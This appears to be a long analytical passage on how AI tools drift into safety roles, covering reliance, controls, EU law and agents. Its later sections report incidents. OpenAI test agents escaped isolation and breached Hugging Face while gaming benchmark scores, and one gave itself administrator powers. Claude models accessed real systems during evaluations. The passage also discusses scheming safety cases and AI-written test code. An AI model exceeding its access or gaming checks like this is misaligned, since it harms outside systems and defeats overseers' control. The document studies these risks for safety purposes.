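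Explaining an AI's output is a weaker remedy. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and can occasionally increase trust in wrong recommendations.

Asking for the person's judgment before revealing the AI's has a clearer rationale, because the person has to search without knowing what the tool found. Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori say such "cognitive-forcing" techniques might help. The Spanish consultations give a rough upper limit on the benefit. If seeing the assistant's suggestions caused the whole difference, hiding them until the doctor had answered would reduce agreement with wrong suggestions from 55.8 to 38.8 per cent. People could also undo the benefit by changing a correct first answer after seeing a wrong suggestion, or by answering carelessly at first because they know the AI's answer will follow.

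The method produces useful records, because an operator who keeps both the person's answer and the tool's can count how often the person catches what the tool missed. It suits a radiologist reading a stored image better than an endoscopist working with a moving camera or a pilot with seconds to react.

Clinicians most often propose regular practice without the tool as the remedy. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend scheduled work or simulation with the AI off, and separate audits of performance with and without it. The evidence that practice preserves skill is thin and mixed. The Polish endoscopists worked without AI in nearly half of their examinations after it was introduced, so if their loss of skill was real, that much practice did not prevent it. In the Japanese hospital, where endoscopists also alternated, rates did not fall. The separate audits are easier to justify, because without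 them a hospital would not know which of these two patterns it was following.

A planned outage, in which an operator switches the tool off on a chosen day, tests the organisation more than the individual. It may reveal that nobody can find the old procedure, that a supplier has removed a manual screen, or that the shift has too few staff. It would not reveal a loss of skill like the one in Poland, because a hospital would need about 820 examinations in each period to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent. That is more than all four Polish centres performed in the three months before they introduced the AI. Staff who know that the tool is off will also search more carefully, so an outage provides no evidence about whether they would notice wrong advice. To test that, an operator has to insert known errors among the tool's real outputs and have someone ready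 to intercept any that staff miss.

### Silently wrong, or absent, for a day

An operator can judge a tool's role from how people use it by asking two questions about an ordinary working day:

1. If the tool were wrong all day and gave no sign of it, what would stop its errors from causing harm?
2. If the tool were unavailable all day, could the staff who are actually on duty do the work safely?

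The tool has a safety role if either failure would make harm materially more likely than the assurance case allows. When people lose a tool that improves safety, they return to their earlier performance, which is acceptable if the case still relies on that level. But if the owner has since claimed credit for the improvement, or the staff can no longer match their earlier performance, losing the tool leaves them performing below the level the case assumes.

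The two questions can have different answers, as these hypothetical cases show.

| Tool and how people use it | Silently wrong for a day | Absent for a day |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts a plant's energy bill | Costs money | Costs money |
| Sorts maintenance reports, and engineers trust the "routine" label | A dangerous fault may wait for weeks | Engineers read every report, as before |
| Drafts scan reports, which radiologists check fully against the images | Radiologists correct the drafts | Too few radiologists remain, and urgent scans wait |
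| Watches patients' vital signs on a ward that has cut its night staff | Nobody notices that a patient is deteriorating | Nobody notices that a patient is deteriorating |

Only the energy forecast has a non-safety role. An operator who asked only about outages would miss the report sorter's safety role, and one who asked only about wrong outputs would miss the drafting tool's.

A day is a convenient length of failure to assume, but the analysis has to follow the consequences for longer. If the sorter files a report of a stuck relief valve as routine on Monday, the valve may not have to open until the following month. The assumed failure should last more than a day if staff would need longer to notice the fault or restore the service. Even a one-minute failure can be dangerous if someone is relying on the tool to guide an aircraft.

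Staffing can change the answer to the second question even if everyone's skills stay the same. Say a plant receives 200 maintenance reports a day and an engineer can read 40, so reading them all takes five engineers. After a good year with the sorter, the plant keeps only two engineers, who read the urgent queue. If the sorter then becomes unavailable, they can read 80 reports a day, leaving 120 unread each day, any of which could describe a dangerous fault.

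The nuclear regulators advise operators to consider keeping a minimum level of qualification for jobs that AI augments, and to support appropriate human redundancy. Qualifications alone would not help this plant, because its two remaining engineers are as competent as before. Keeping all five engineers would help, but would lose most of the labour savings.

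## Which controls can stop role drift?

When a plant cuts the number of engineers who read its maintenance reports from five to two, the AI that sorts those reports gains a safety role, even though its software is unchanged. To prevent this, someone with the power to object has to notice that people are no longer using the AI in the way engineers assessed. Operators, suppliers and regulators have six main controls, which the table matches to the four technical routes into a safety role and to growing human reliance.

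| Control | Who enforces it | Drift it can catch | Drift it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written intended use with named exclusions | The operator's managers, sometimes a regulator | Reuse in a new place, growth of authority | Growing reliance |
| Register of uses and dependencies | The operator's engineers and auditors | A safety system starting to use the output | Informal uses that nobody enters |
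| Fresh hazard analysis at every change | Whoever approves changes, sometimes a regulator | Any route, if someone reports the change | Gradual changes that nobody reports |
| Technical limits on outputs and connections | The equipment, until someone alters the settings | Growth of authority, new connections | Removal of a backup, growing reliance |
| Monitoring of actual use | The operator | Growing reliance, new users | A sudden change between two reviews |
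| Supplier terms that forbid safety use | The supplier, and courts after an accident | Reuse that the customer does openly | Anything the supplier cannot see |

These matches are inferences from how the controls work, because nobody seems to have measured how often any of them catches role drift.

### Stating the permitted use

An operator can start by writing down what the AI is for, in enough detail that a colleague would recognise a different use. For the report sorter, the operator could write that the AI puts maintenance reports in an urgent or a routine queue for engineers who read every original within a day. "Supports maintenance" would be too vague because it fits almost anything the sorter might do. The operator would also write down that nobody may let the AI close a report, set inspection dates from its labels, or install it at a site where staff report gas leaks on the same form.

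The daily reading belongs in the statement because the sorter is in a non-safety role only while the reading continues. If the statement described only the software, a manager could stop the reading and still comply with the statement.

*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US cyber-security agency CISA wrote with Australian and other partners, advises that AI such as large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology. This term covers the equipment and software that monitor or control physical processes. The nine agencies, from seven countries, explain that AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions independently and can invent plausible but false information. Their wording allows exceptions, but they do not say what would justify one.

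A plant could follow this advice and still have role drift. According to CISA, language models typically run on a company's business network, sometimes using data exported from the plant. The report sorter could be one of these models. If it labels a stuck relief valve as routine, an engineer who trusts the label leaves the valve stuck, even though the sorter itself made no safety decision. The exclusion would work better if it named the output and its user, for example by forbidding planners to postpone a relief-valve inspection because of the AI's label.

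### Listing what depends on the AI

CISA also advises operators to inventory their AI components and any other components that rely on them. Listing the dependent components is harder than listing the AI a company has bought, but it would reveal when a safety system starts using an AI's output.

In the hypothetical clinic described earlier, prescribing software began using a medicines list that an AI had written to check for dangerous drug combinations. A register entry for the AI would list every person and system that uses the list, each one's backup, and the date of the last hazard analysis. When staff added the prescribing software to the entry, they would see that a safety check now depended on the AI and that the last hazard analysis was done before the software began using the list.

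The register works only if people keep it up to date. CISA recommends logging the AI's inputs and outputs, and giving the AI an identity in the logs that distinguishes it from ordinary users and machines. An auditor could then compare the programs that read the AI's output with those in the register. This comparison would miss manual copying, such as a planner copying the AI's labels into a spreadsheet every Friday.

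Owners may also have AI without knowing it. CISA reports that some industrial devices now come with AI built in, and advises owners to ask suppliers how they embed it and where they host the models. It also recommends requiring a software bill of materials, which lists a program's components.

### Repeating the hazard analysis

Engineers already have a procedure for changes to safety systems. The IET refers to IEC 61508, which calls for an analysis of how each proposed modification or upgrade would affect safety. The same procedure could catch any kind of drift in AI used in non-safety roles, as long as "change" includes new users, fewer staff and the loss of a backup as well as new software.

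To find possible failures, analysts can go through a standard set of guide words, which the IET lists. Suppose the plant wants its scheduling software to set inspection dates from the sorter's urgency labels. For "none", the analysts ask what happens if a report gets no label, and they may find that the software never schedules an inspection. For "opposite", they consider an urgent report with a routine label, and for "too late", a label that arrives after the week's schedule is fixed. The IET suggests including a data scientist, who may recognise failures unfamiliar to the others.

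An AI's risks can also change between formal modifications, as its data or surroundings change. The IET compares this to a job whose risks depend on conditions at the site that day, so that the crew holds a short safety briefing just before starting. For AI, it recommends considering a similar "dynamic" risk assessment alongside regular monitoring. It makes three more specific suggestions:

- After a change to the model, automated tests can check it against the original pass criteria.
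- If an AI assistant does work for which a person would have to pass a competence test, the operator can define criteria for the AI and test it at regular intervals.
- If engineers retrain a safety-related AI because its data have drifted, they should verify it again and update the assurance case before returning it to service.

Tests against the original criteria are good at detecting when a model has deteriorated, but they would miss most role drift, because a new role needs new criteria. A fire-detecting camera would still pass the original tests on the day someone moved it to a room full of safety equipment, since neither the model nor the tests would have changed.

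A formal analysis can also leave out important risks. CISA's fictional assessment of an AI that predicts industrial generator failures 30 days ahead lists only the risk that bad predictions could lead the company to replace equipment prematurely. The example requires reliable detection of failures but does not list a missed failure as a risk, even though the project aims to cut maintenance costs by 15 per cent. In the nuclear regulators' turbine example, too little maintenance led to extra demands on a reactor's protection system.

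### Limits the AI cannot exceed

A technical limit works even when nobody remembers the written rule. The IET gives the example of an AI assistant that approves tasks automatically but may not approve safety-related ones without human oversight. The report sorter's account could similarly have permission to label a report but not to close it. Anyone who wanted the AI to close duplicates would have to ask the administrator for that permission, and the administrator could refuse until engineers had analysed the hazards.

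CISA prefers to limit connections so that the plant's network sends data out to the AI, but the AI has no standing access to the plant. This makes it much harder for the AI, or an attacker who has taken it over, to change a valve setting. But the scheduling software may be on the same business network as the sorter, where it can read the labels freely, so the operator must also restrict which programs can read the sorter's output.

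A limit can also hinder reuse. For example, the fire camera's software could run only with cameras whose serial numbers the operator has approved for a particular building, which is more dependable than relying on the model to recognise an unfamiliar room. But no limit on the AI can make engineers read the original reports or stop a manager from reassigning those engineers. An administrator can also remove a limit in minutes, so changes to the limits need the same approval as changes to the AI.

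### Watching how people use it

Operators usually monitor an AI's performance. CISA describes suitable monitoring for an AI that recommends maintenance and can only read plant data. This monitoring includes a statistical check for unusual predictions, dashboards for staff, and a log of inputs, outputs and times. These measures can show that the AI has begun to behave differently, but the operator has to record what people do with the output to detect whether they are relying on it more.

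Suppose the share of original reports that the plant's engineers open within a day falls from 98 per cent in January to 60 per cent in June, while the AI's error rate stays at 1 per cent. A dashboard that shows only accuracy would give no warning, although the engineers' backup reading now covers over a third fewer reports. The plant can set a threshold in advance, such as 95 per cent, and require that the reading be restored or the sorter classified again if the share falls below it.

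Staff can defeat this measure by opening reports without reading them, especially if managers use the figures to judge individuals. Planting reports with known answers would show whether staff are reading them. The operator has to do most of this work itself, since suppliers rarely have access to such records. EU law will require providers to monitor high-risk AI after sale, but not AI they have classed as lower-risk, and drift into a safety role often starts with AI in that lower-risk class.

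### What suppliers can forbid or disclose

A supplier can forbid safety uses in its licence. This warns careful customers and may help the supplier withdraw support or resist a claim for damages. But it is a weak way to detect drift, because the supplier seldom sees how a customer uses the output, and a court is likely to consider the clause only after an accident.

The clause may also conflict with how the supplier sells the product. Under the EU's AI Act, sales material counts towards a system's intended purpose (amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). A supplier that advertises a tool for spotting dangerous faults would therefore have trouble relying on small print that excludes safety use. The Act also defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which can result from predictable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems.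 A supplier could foresee, for example, that customers would connect a medicines list to prescribing software.

CISA advises customers to negotiate contracts that explicitly detail AI features, and says AI vendors should disclose any indication that the AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action. Contracts should also specify when the customer can switch AI features on or off. These terms help when the supplier causes the drift. For example, if an update to the maintenance software adds a feature that automatically closes duplicate reports, a plant that learns of it beforehand can leave the feature off until engineers have analysed it.

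### A promotion review for the fire camera

The six controls can alert an operator that a role is changing, but someone still has to decide whether to allow the change. A promotion review could have six steps:

1. Describe the new role and repeat the hazard analysis.
2. Set the acceptance criteria.
3. Fix the version of the AI.
4. Collect evidence that matches the new role.
5. Ask independent reviewers to decide.
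6. Set the triggers for demotion, meaning a return to the non-safety role.

Suppose a plant wants to move its fire camera from the auxiliary building to the equipment room, where it would supplement the existing smoke detectors.

According to the hazard analysis, a missed fire could destroy equipment that protects the plant, and a false alarm could do damage if it opened a water spray above electrical cabinets. The plant therefore allows the camera to sound an alarm but not to start the spray.

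The analysis also supplies the main acceptance criterion. A fire starts in the room about once in 20 years, and the smoke detectors miss one fire in 100, so a fire goes undetected about once in 2,000 years. The owner wants to reduce this to once in 200,000 years. To meet that target, the camera can miss at most one in 100 of the fires the smoke detectors miss. A miss rate of one in 100 is the upper end of the band for integrity level 2.

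By the 3/*n* rule, the camera has to detect about 300 fires without a miss. These have to be fires that smoke detectors tend to miss, for example because ventilation carries the smoke away from the detectors. A camera that relied on visible smoke might do well on ordinary fires but badly on these.

The plant has to set the criteria before testing, including how many attempts the developer may make. A model that misses one fire in 100 has about a 5 per cent chance of detecting all 300. If the developer could submit ten such models, each with a fresh set of fires, the chance that at least one passed would be about 40 per cent. The plant could allow a single miss, but it would then need about 475 fires to support the same claim.

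A fixed version keeps the model, its alarm threshold, the lens and the camera's position unchanged. The IET extends this kind of control to data, communications, operating systems and third-party code. If the developer has retrained the model since it ran in the auxiliary building, the plant cannot simply count relevant fires from the old record towards the 300.

The plant can stage fires in a mock-up to look for misses, and run the camera silently in the real room to count false alarms. The IET advises keeping test data sufficiently independent of training data, and says that using separate teams for development and testing could strengthen that independence. CISA recommends testing first on equipment built for testing, then on more realistic systems outside production, and only then in production.

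The reviewers should not have built the camera or stand to gain from its approval. They need to see the failed tests as well as the successful ones, and have the authority to refuse approval. A suitable group might include a fire engineer, a data scientist and a control-room operator who knows how staff respond to alarms.

The reviewers could approve the camera for this room only, on condition that the smoke detectors stay. If the detectors were removed, the plant would expect an undetected fire about once in 2,000 years, the same as before the camera's promotion, even if the camera still missed only one fire in 100.

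Removing the smoke detectors should therefore trigger demotion, or at least a new review. So should a model update, a change in the room's contents, or a missed test fire. Suppose staff test the camera each month by showing it five recorded fires on a screen. If dirt on the lens had raised its miss rate to 10 per cent, one monthly test would have a 41 per cent chance of revealing the problem, and three would have a 79 per cent chance.

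Reducing an AI's role has to be practical as well as permitted. CISA recommends setting thresholds at which a plant reverts to systems without AI, which is possible only if those systems still work. The Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission, UK Office for Nuclear Regulation and US Nuclear Regulatory Commission suggest considering how findings from monitoring an organisation's safety culture could lead to changes in a system's design, including returning functions from the AI to people.

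### Legal duties when the purpose changes

Under Article 25 of the EU's AI Act, a company that changes the purpose of an AI system so that it becomes high-risk takes on the duties of the provider. If a water company bought an AI to forecast demand and then made it a safety component in the operation of the water supply, the company would have to meet the same requirements as the developer of a high-risk system, such as managing risks, keeping technical documentation and assessing conformity with the Act.

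Under the wording the EU adopted in 2024, the original supplier must cooperate with the new provider and supply the necessary information, but it does not have to hand over documentation if it clearly specified that nobody may change its system into a high-risk one. Suppliers therefore have a legal reason to exclude high-risk uses, and a customer who ignores the exclusion may have to prove the system safe without the supplier's help. The EU's 2026 Omnibus made breaches of the duty to cooperate, and of a related duty to make written agreements with component suppliers, punishable by fines.

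Article 25 is among the high-risk rules that the Omnibus postponed. They apply from these dates:

| AI system | High-risk rules apply from |
|---|---|
| Uses in Annex III, such as safety components in the water supply | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products that need outside assessment | 2 August 2028 |

A high-risk system already on the market by the deadline comes under the EU AI Act's rules only if its design later changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The Act's preamble extends this exemption to new units of the same type and model, as long as the design stays the same. The exemption is a poor fit for role drift, because most of the ways a system can move into a safety role leave its design unchanged. The Act does not directly settle whether the rules apply when a customer gives an old, lower-risk system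 a high-risk purpose after the deadline. The customer might argue that the design is the same, while a regulator might reply that the customer has put a new high-risk system into service.

The Omnibus also moved machinery into the group of products, including cars and aircraft, to which only a few of the AI Act's articles apply, and Article 25 is not one of them. The Commission must instead write AI requirements into the machinery rules, to apply by 2 August 2028. Those requirements need not reflect Article 25 either, although machinery law has its own rule for people who substantially modify a machine.

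Britain's medical-device rules also depend on intended purpose, but the MHRA leaves the manufacturer to reassess an AI scribe. The EU's AI Act goes further by placing duties on whoever changes the purpose. An EU hospital that started using a scribe's summaries to decide which patients to see first could become the provider under Article 25 if the new use was high-risk.

Both laws deal better with reuse and growth of scope than with the other kinds of drift. If a plant dismisses the engineers who used to check an AI, more depends on the AI, but the AI's intended purpose may not have changed. Safety regulators may still have powers over the plant as a whole, but neither law is likely to make anyone reassess the AI.

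### A nuclear trial on paper

The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA), an intergovernmental body, has tested how regulators and companies might assess an AI that monitors a nuclear plant's live data for anomalies. *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (Nuclear News, 2026) describes the first cycle of this work. Regulators, plant operators and technologists from several countries wrote a description of the AI's use and a mock assurance case, then examined both in two workshops.

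The participants thought the AI could detect deviations early, improve safety margins and reduce costs. As controls, they suggested independent checks of the data, records that let auditors trace it, and tight limits to keep the AI within the conditions it was trained on. They wanted other barriers to remain for high-stakes decisions. Fixed rules or physics-based models could corroborate the AI's output, or the AI could provide a second analysis alongside conventional methods. They concluded that being able to explain an AI's output is not enough for uses with greater safety consequences.

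Participants in the exercise considered using the AI to justify running the plant closer to its operating limits, which resembles role drift. An AI that adds early warnings to a plant with wide margins may do little harm if it misses something. As an invented example, suppose a component normally runs at 280°C with a limit of 300°C, and a fault raises its temperature by 1°C a minute. If the AI gives no warning, operators still have 20 minutes to notice the rise on their instruments. If the AI has been used to justify running at 295°C, they have only five minutes, so if they need ten to respond, the plant depends on the AI's warning.

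The same AI detects anomalies in both cases, so a written purpose such as "anomaly detection" would not reveal the change. A hazard analysis would reveal it if the plant treated a higher operating temperature as a change to the AI's role. In response, the participants stressed the need for diverse and redundant barriers.

The NEA exercise is evidence of what informed people consider necessary and what questions they cannot yet answer. Nuclear News reports that such AI remained hard to justify technically. But the participants examined a mock case rather than a working plant, so their conclusions are not evidence that any of these controls prevents harm.

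### Would operators comply?

Written controls may produce little besides paperwork. CISA states that its guidance is entirely voluntary, and the nuclear regulators state that their joint paper is neither a requirement nor guidance. Mandatory documents can also fail. Boeing had certification plans and safety assessments for the 737 MAX, but did not update some of them when it gave MCAS more authority. A register or a statement of intended use helps only if someone checks it against how the system is actually used and can stop that use.

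Companies also have reasons to class an AI as low-risk. The preamble to the European Union's Omnibus makes the provider responsible for determining whether its system has a safety function. Suppose a provider would save €500,000 by wrongly classing its product as lower-risk. If inspectors check 2 per cent of products and recognise half of the wrong classifications they check, the provider has a 1 per cent chance of being caught. The fine would have to be €50 million for the expected penalty to equal the saving. If inspectors checked 20 per cent of products, a €5 million fine would be enough. Lawsuits and loss of reputation also deter providers, but a large statutory fine cannot by itself make up for rare inspections.

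The AI Act requires providers to document and register exemptions from Annex III, which makes a wrong exemption easier for inspectors to find. The Omnibus reduced the information required for registration but kept the duty, and its preamble says authorities should be able to request the provider's assessment. The duty does not help when a provider concludes that its system was never a safety component, because that system need not be registered.

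The same incentive exists inside an operator if the manager who would pay for a promotion review also decides whether a change needs one. A separate safety department could make that decision instead, or recheck a random sample of the manager's decisions. It would need its own budget, since a department funded by the project may hesitate to delay the project.

A third objection is that thorough controls would discourage useful AI. If a company has 200 AI uses and each changes five times a year, a 40-hour hazard analysis of every change would take 40,000 hours, or more than 20 people working full-time for a year. The company could instead check whether each change affects where the AI is used, its permissions, its backup, or who or what uses its output. If this check takes ten minutes and 5 per cent of changes then need a full analysis, the total falls to about 2,170 hours, or little more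 than one person's working year.

The quick screen can miss changes that create a safety role. If 20 of the 1,000 changes do so and the screen detects 90 per cent of them, two go through every year without a full analysis. But a heavier process could miss more, because staff who want to avoid it may use AI tools without telling anyone, and neither the register nor the hazard analysis would then cover those tools. It seems better to screen every change briefly and do a demanding review of the few that need it, although the right balance depends on how bad a missed change could be.

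Of the six controls, technical limits have the strongest support from experience. The Therac-20's interlocks, for example, kept a software error from injuring patients. That evidence concerns physical barriers around conventional software, so it supports limits on what an AI can do to equipment more than limits on which programs may read its output. The case for registers, exclusions and supplier terms rests mainly on expert judgment and on accidents in which nobody accurately understood a component's role.

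Operators could collect better evidence themselves by submitting fictitious change requests, such as a proposal to reduce the daily reading or to connect an AI's output to a safety system, and counting how many their staff refer for full analysis. If staff referred 27 out of 30, the detection rate would be 90 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 73 to 98 per cent. This would test only how staff handle changes that someone reports. To find unreported changes, auditors would have to watch how people work with the output in a random sample of AI uses and compare that with the written purpose.

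## Does the approach work for general-purpose models and agents?

Staging by role relies on a system having a known function, because engineers can trace that function's failures. A plant's report sorter has one job, so the plant can write down what it is for. A large language model has no single function. The same model might sort a plant's maintenance reports, draft its operating procedures and write code for its control system, and the company that trained it may not know about any of these uses.

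An agent is an AI that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser, a command line or a company's own software. This adds another difficulty, because an agent can do harm along the way even if it completes the task correctly. Suppose the plant gives an agent a login to the maintenance system to sort reports. If the agent deletes old work orders to make the system run faster, every label may be right, but the plant has lost its record of which valves need repair. An analyst who asked only what happens when a label is wrong, late or missing would miss this hazard.

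### Who can do the hazard analysis?

Bloomfield and Rushby divide traditional safety engineering into eight steps. In the first five, engineers describe the system's surroundings, say what the system must do, look for hazards, write safety requirements, and check that these requirements deal with every hazard. They then specify how the system will work, build and verify it, and present the whole argument in an assurance case.

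Any trained model is hard to specify and verify. The first five steps are also difficult for a foundation model, a general-purpose model that other companies build into their products, because its developer does not know where it will run or what other equipment could make up for its mistakes. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore leave those five steps to the companies that build the applications.

The company running a plant knows that a "routine" label can leave a relief valve stuck, but the model's developer cannot know this. The plant company, in turn, knows little about how the developer trained the model or what the next version will do, so neither company can complete the analysis alone.

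A developer could instead assume the worst about where its model will end up. Bloomfield and Rushby think AI companies did roughly this at a 2024 summit in Seoul, where they made safety commitments that concentrate on malicious users and catastrophic harm. Bloomfield and Rushby object that nobody explained why these cases were chosen. They also point out that companies may now put frontier models (the most advanced general-purpose ones) into narrow products instead of building custom software, where an ordinary mistake by the model can hurt someone even if no user is malicious.

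Other industries have a way to divide the work. The maker of a component that complies with IEC 61508 supplies a safety manual, and ISO 26262 lets a supplier develop a car part without knowing which car it will go into, provided the supplier states the assumptions its safety claims depend on. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) recommends that AI developers supply a similar "component safety case" with each model. It would contain the conditions of use, the known ways the model can fail, and capability test results for an identified version. Frontier developers do not currently supply one.

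Barrett and colleagues tried to use the nearest substitute, a published argument by Google DeepMind that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by scheming (covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend). The argument covered use inside Google and assumed Google's oversight, which a customer does not receive with the model. It also concerned only severe harm, which Barrett and colleagues took to mean losses above $1 billion. The fictional customer in their exercise wanted to keep losses below $10 million.

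### One update, many roles

When a developer updates a model, its behaviour can change in every role at once. Suppose a hospital group uses one model in 40 roles, and each update has a 2 per cent chance of making it worse in any given role. If these chances were independent, an update would have about a 55 per cent chance (1 − 0.98⁴⁰) of making the model worse in at least one role.

The errors that a model update causes in different departments are unlikely to be independent. If a new version tends to write shorter answers, it might leave allergies out of medical notes, quantities out of pharmacy orders and room numbers out of repair requests, all in the same week. Most updates might then cause no trouble, while a few might cause trouble in many departments at once.

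The update also restarts the service record in all 40 roles. By the 3/*n* rule, after every update the hospital group would need about 300 error-free cases in each role, or 12,000 in total, to support an error limit of 1 per cent for each role. It would make sense to concentrate this testing on the roles where an error could contribute to harm, but the group would first need to identify them.

An improvement can be dangerous too, since a role may be harmless partly because the model lacks some ability. For example, an administrator might mistakenly give a report sorter access to a command line. This has no consequences as long as the model cannot write working commands, but the next version might be able to. That version could also score higher on every sorting test, so plant staff would see no reason in the results to check the sorter's permissions.

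In Barrett and colleagues' exercise, the customer's safety case covers one configuration for three months. If the customer moves to a newer Gemini model, it has to validate the new configuration before letting the agent merge code into its products again. Until then, it must either keep the old version running or manage without the agent.

### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents' role was to attempt exercises in ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures how well a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. Their answers were meant only to produce a score. The worst likely result of a wrong answer was a misleading score, which might have led OpenAI to choose safeguards that were too weak for the model's eventual release.

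OpenAI assumed that a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, would keep the agents away from the internet and the company's own infrastructure. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the agents were also supposed to be isolated from one another. An internal service supplied software packages so the agents did not need to contact the internet directly. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability.

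The isolation failed, and between 11 and 13 July agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems. OpenAI says in its August 2026 technical report that the agents obtained production credentials and limited internal data and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI found no impact on its own customers' data. This was a security breach rather than a physical accident, so it is only indirect evidence about safety roles. But if a plant relied on similar isolation to keep an agent away from its control network, a failure could have physical consequences.

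METR, which evaluates AI models, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of the agents joined the attack. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI. They had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents they describe as often unreliable, and the earlier incidents during training were outside their scope. OpenAI could redact non-public information, but METR states that the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where its report notes otherwise.

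The harm came from agents looking for other ways to get a passing score on exercises, many of which were unintentionally impossible. OpenAI reports that 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and that these made up 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. OpenAI says the agents were looking for solutions to steal, while METR thinks they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring program worked. In either case, a hazard analysis limited to wrong answers would have missed the breach.

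The package service was a tool for installing software, but it had also become part of the barrier between the agents and everyone else. The agents' isolation from one another depended on it, although METR understands that its makers did not specifically design it to keep users' activities separate. This was not purely a case of role drift, because OpenAI had deliberately used the service to reduce direct contact with the internet.

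OpenAI had several opportunities to notice the problem:

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI's staff saw or did |
|---|---|
| 26 May | Around this date, a team noticed an agent exchanging messages and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | After a security alert, on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
| 5 July | Staff found that agents had taken control of the package service, and shut it down |
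| 7 July | Cyber tests resumed after OpenAI had made repairs |
| 20 July | Staff connected their agents with the breach that Hugging Face had disclosed four days earlier |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed some signs and failed to act on others. OpenAI acknowledges that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. A label such as "test" may make such mistakes more likely, because staff can assume strange behaviour is a fault in the experiment rather than a danger to people outside it.

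### Would an ordinary office agent do the same?

The breach is weak evidence about how often office agents would misbehave, because OpenAI had asked the agents involved to practise hacking, without the safeguards of its products. The company later tested how readily a model would compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym, and found that this tendency could fall more than a hundredfold with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions. However, OpenAI ran the test itself, after the breach, and used only one benchmark.

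Two examples from training show that the problem also occurs outside hacking exercises, in tasks that an analyst would probably have classed as clerical. On 8 May, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using online files that it could not reach. It tried and failed to break through the package service to get them. Another agent had to publish a post with a particular time on it, but the test website offered no way to set the time. The agent gave itself administrator powers on the test computer and used them to change the time.

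After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, checked its own records and found a different kind of failure. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems at three organisations. Tarre (2026) explains in *Anthropic says Claude models accessed real systems in tests* that the models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, in which a player breaks into a practice system to retrieve a piece of data. The instructions said that the environment was simulated and had no internet access, but someone had misconfigured the outside test environments, so the models could reach the internet.

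An agent in that position could cause harm while doing the kind of work it had been told to do, because the target was real. The mistake was in the description of the surroundings, the first of Bloomfield and Rushby's eight steps. Paganini (2026), in *Anthropic Finds Claude Breached Real Companies During Security Evaluations*, reports that the three models involved each behaved differently once there was evidence that the targets were real. An operator therefore cannot count on an agent to notice that its instructions are mistaken and stop.

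Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found unauthorised access in six, or about one in 23,500. It would be a mistake to compare this rate with an integrity level, because if the isolation worked in most of those runs, they provide little evidence of what Claude does when isolation fails. If, for illustration, only 60 runs had a real opening to the internet, the rate in those runs would be one in ten.

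The incidents also went unnoticed for some time. The earliest took place in April, about three months before the review (Willison, 2026). Until the review, Anthropic's record of harmless testing would have looked better than it was.

### Drift inside AI companies

AI companies use their own models to develop software, including the software that tests and monitors later models. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes how such a model could gradually come to be used for safety-relevant work. The review does not measure whether this has happened in any team at Google.

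In the projection, teams start by using a model for low-risk work such as code review, unit tests (checks on small pieces of a program) and documentation. The model does this well, so the teams give it more autonomy and check less of its work. They hand over tasks that senior engineers used to do, at first with supervision and later with little. Eventually the model writes most of the new software, and the staff no longer understand the software well enough to notice when something goes wrong.

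This could happen with a model that never pursues a goal of its own. Suppose a model writes a program that grades later models on a safety test, and it accidentally leaves out one category of dangerous answers. A reviewer who knows the test well might notice the omission, but one who has approved hundreds of good changes from the same model may only skim the code. Later models would then pass a test that no longer covers those answers.

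A company that starts by using a model to review code may already depend on it for safety, even if the company considers the role low-risk. Code review has a safety role whenever the code performs a safety function and nobody else would find a fault the model missed.

The review describes this pathway as highly plausible without robust oversight, mainly because similar drift has occurred in other industries. That is stronger evidence for the projected direction than for the projected speed. A company could measure the drift by recording what share of AI-written changes to its safety tests human reviewers check line by line, and how many planted faults they catch.

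### A coding agent for a robot maker

Barrett and colleagues' 2026 exercise shows how a company might decide whether to deploy a coding agent. Over 12 weeks, a four-person team, supported by a research leader and the method's developer, played safety experts and decision-makers at a fictional company, RobotCorp. RobotCorp makes robots that share a workspace with people, for example in car factories. Its chief executive wants an agent based on Gemini 2.5 to write product code faster and more cheaply.

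The team first proposed using the AI throughout the company. When it could not resolve some objections to DeepMind's argument, it narrowed the proposal to a coding agent for product development. This agent would have a safety role from the first day, because faulty code could make a robot strike a worker. The team then widened the system under analysis to include the robots and the software development process. It also added controls to monitor the code and to help keep the robots safe if harmful code got through.

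These changes did not produce a case for deployment. The team instead considered a less critical question, whether to invest in developing the controls and gathering evidence for a later deployment decision. This is like a promotion review that approves more testing but no new role. Having this option is useful because a company that could only deploy or reject a system might deploy it on weak evidence.

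Several serious objections remained open:

- The agent might act faster than people could respond.
- The controls might share a way of failing.
- Nobody had derived the numerical target in the main safety claim, one in 10,000.
- If RobotCorp restricted the agent's use by its safety and cyber-security teams, forbidden use might go undetected.

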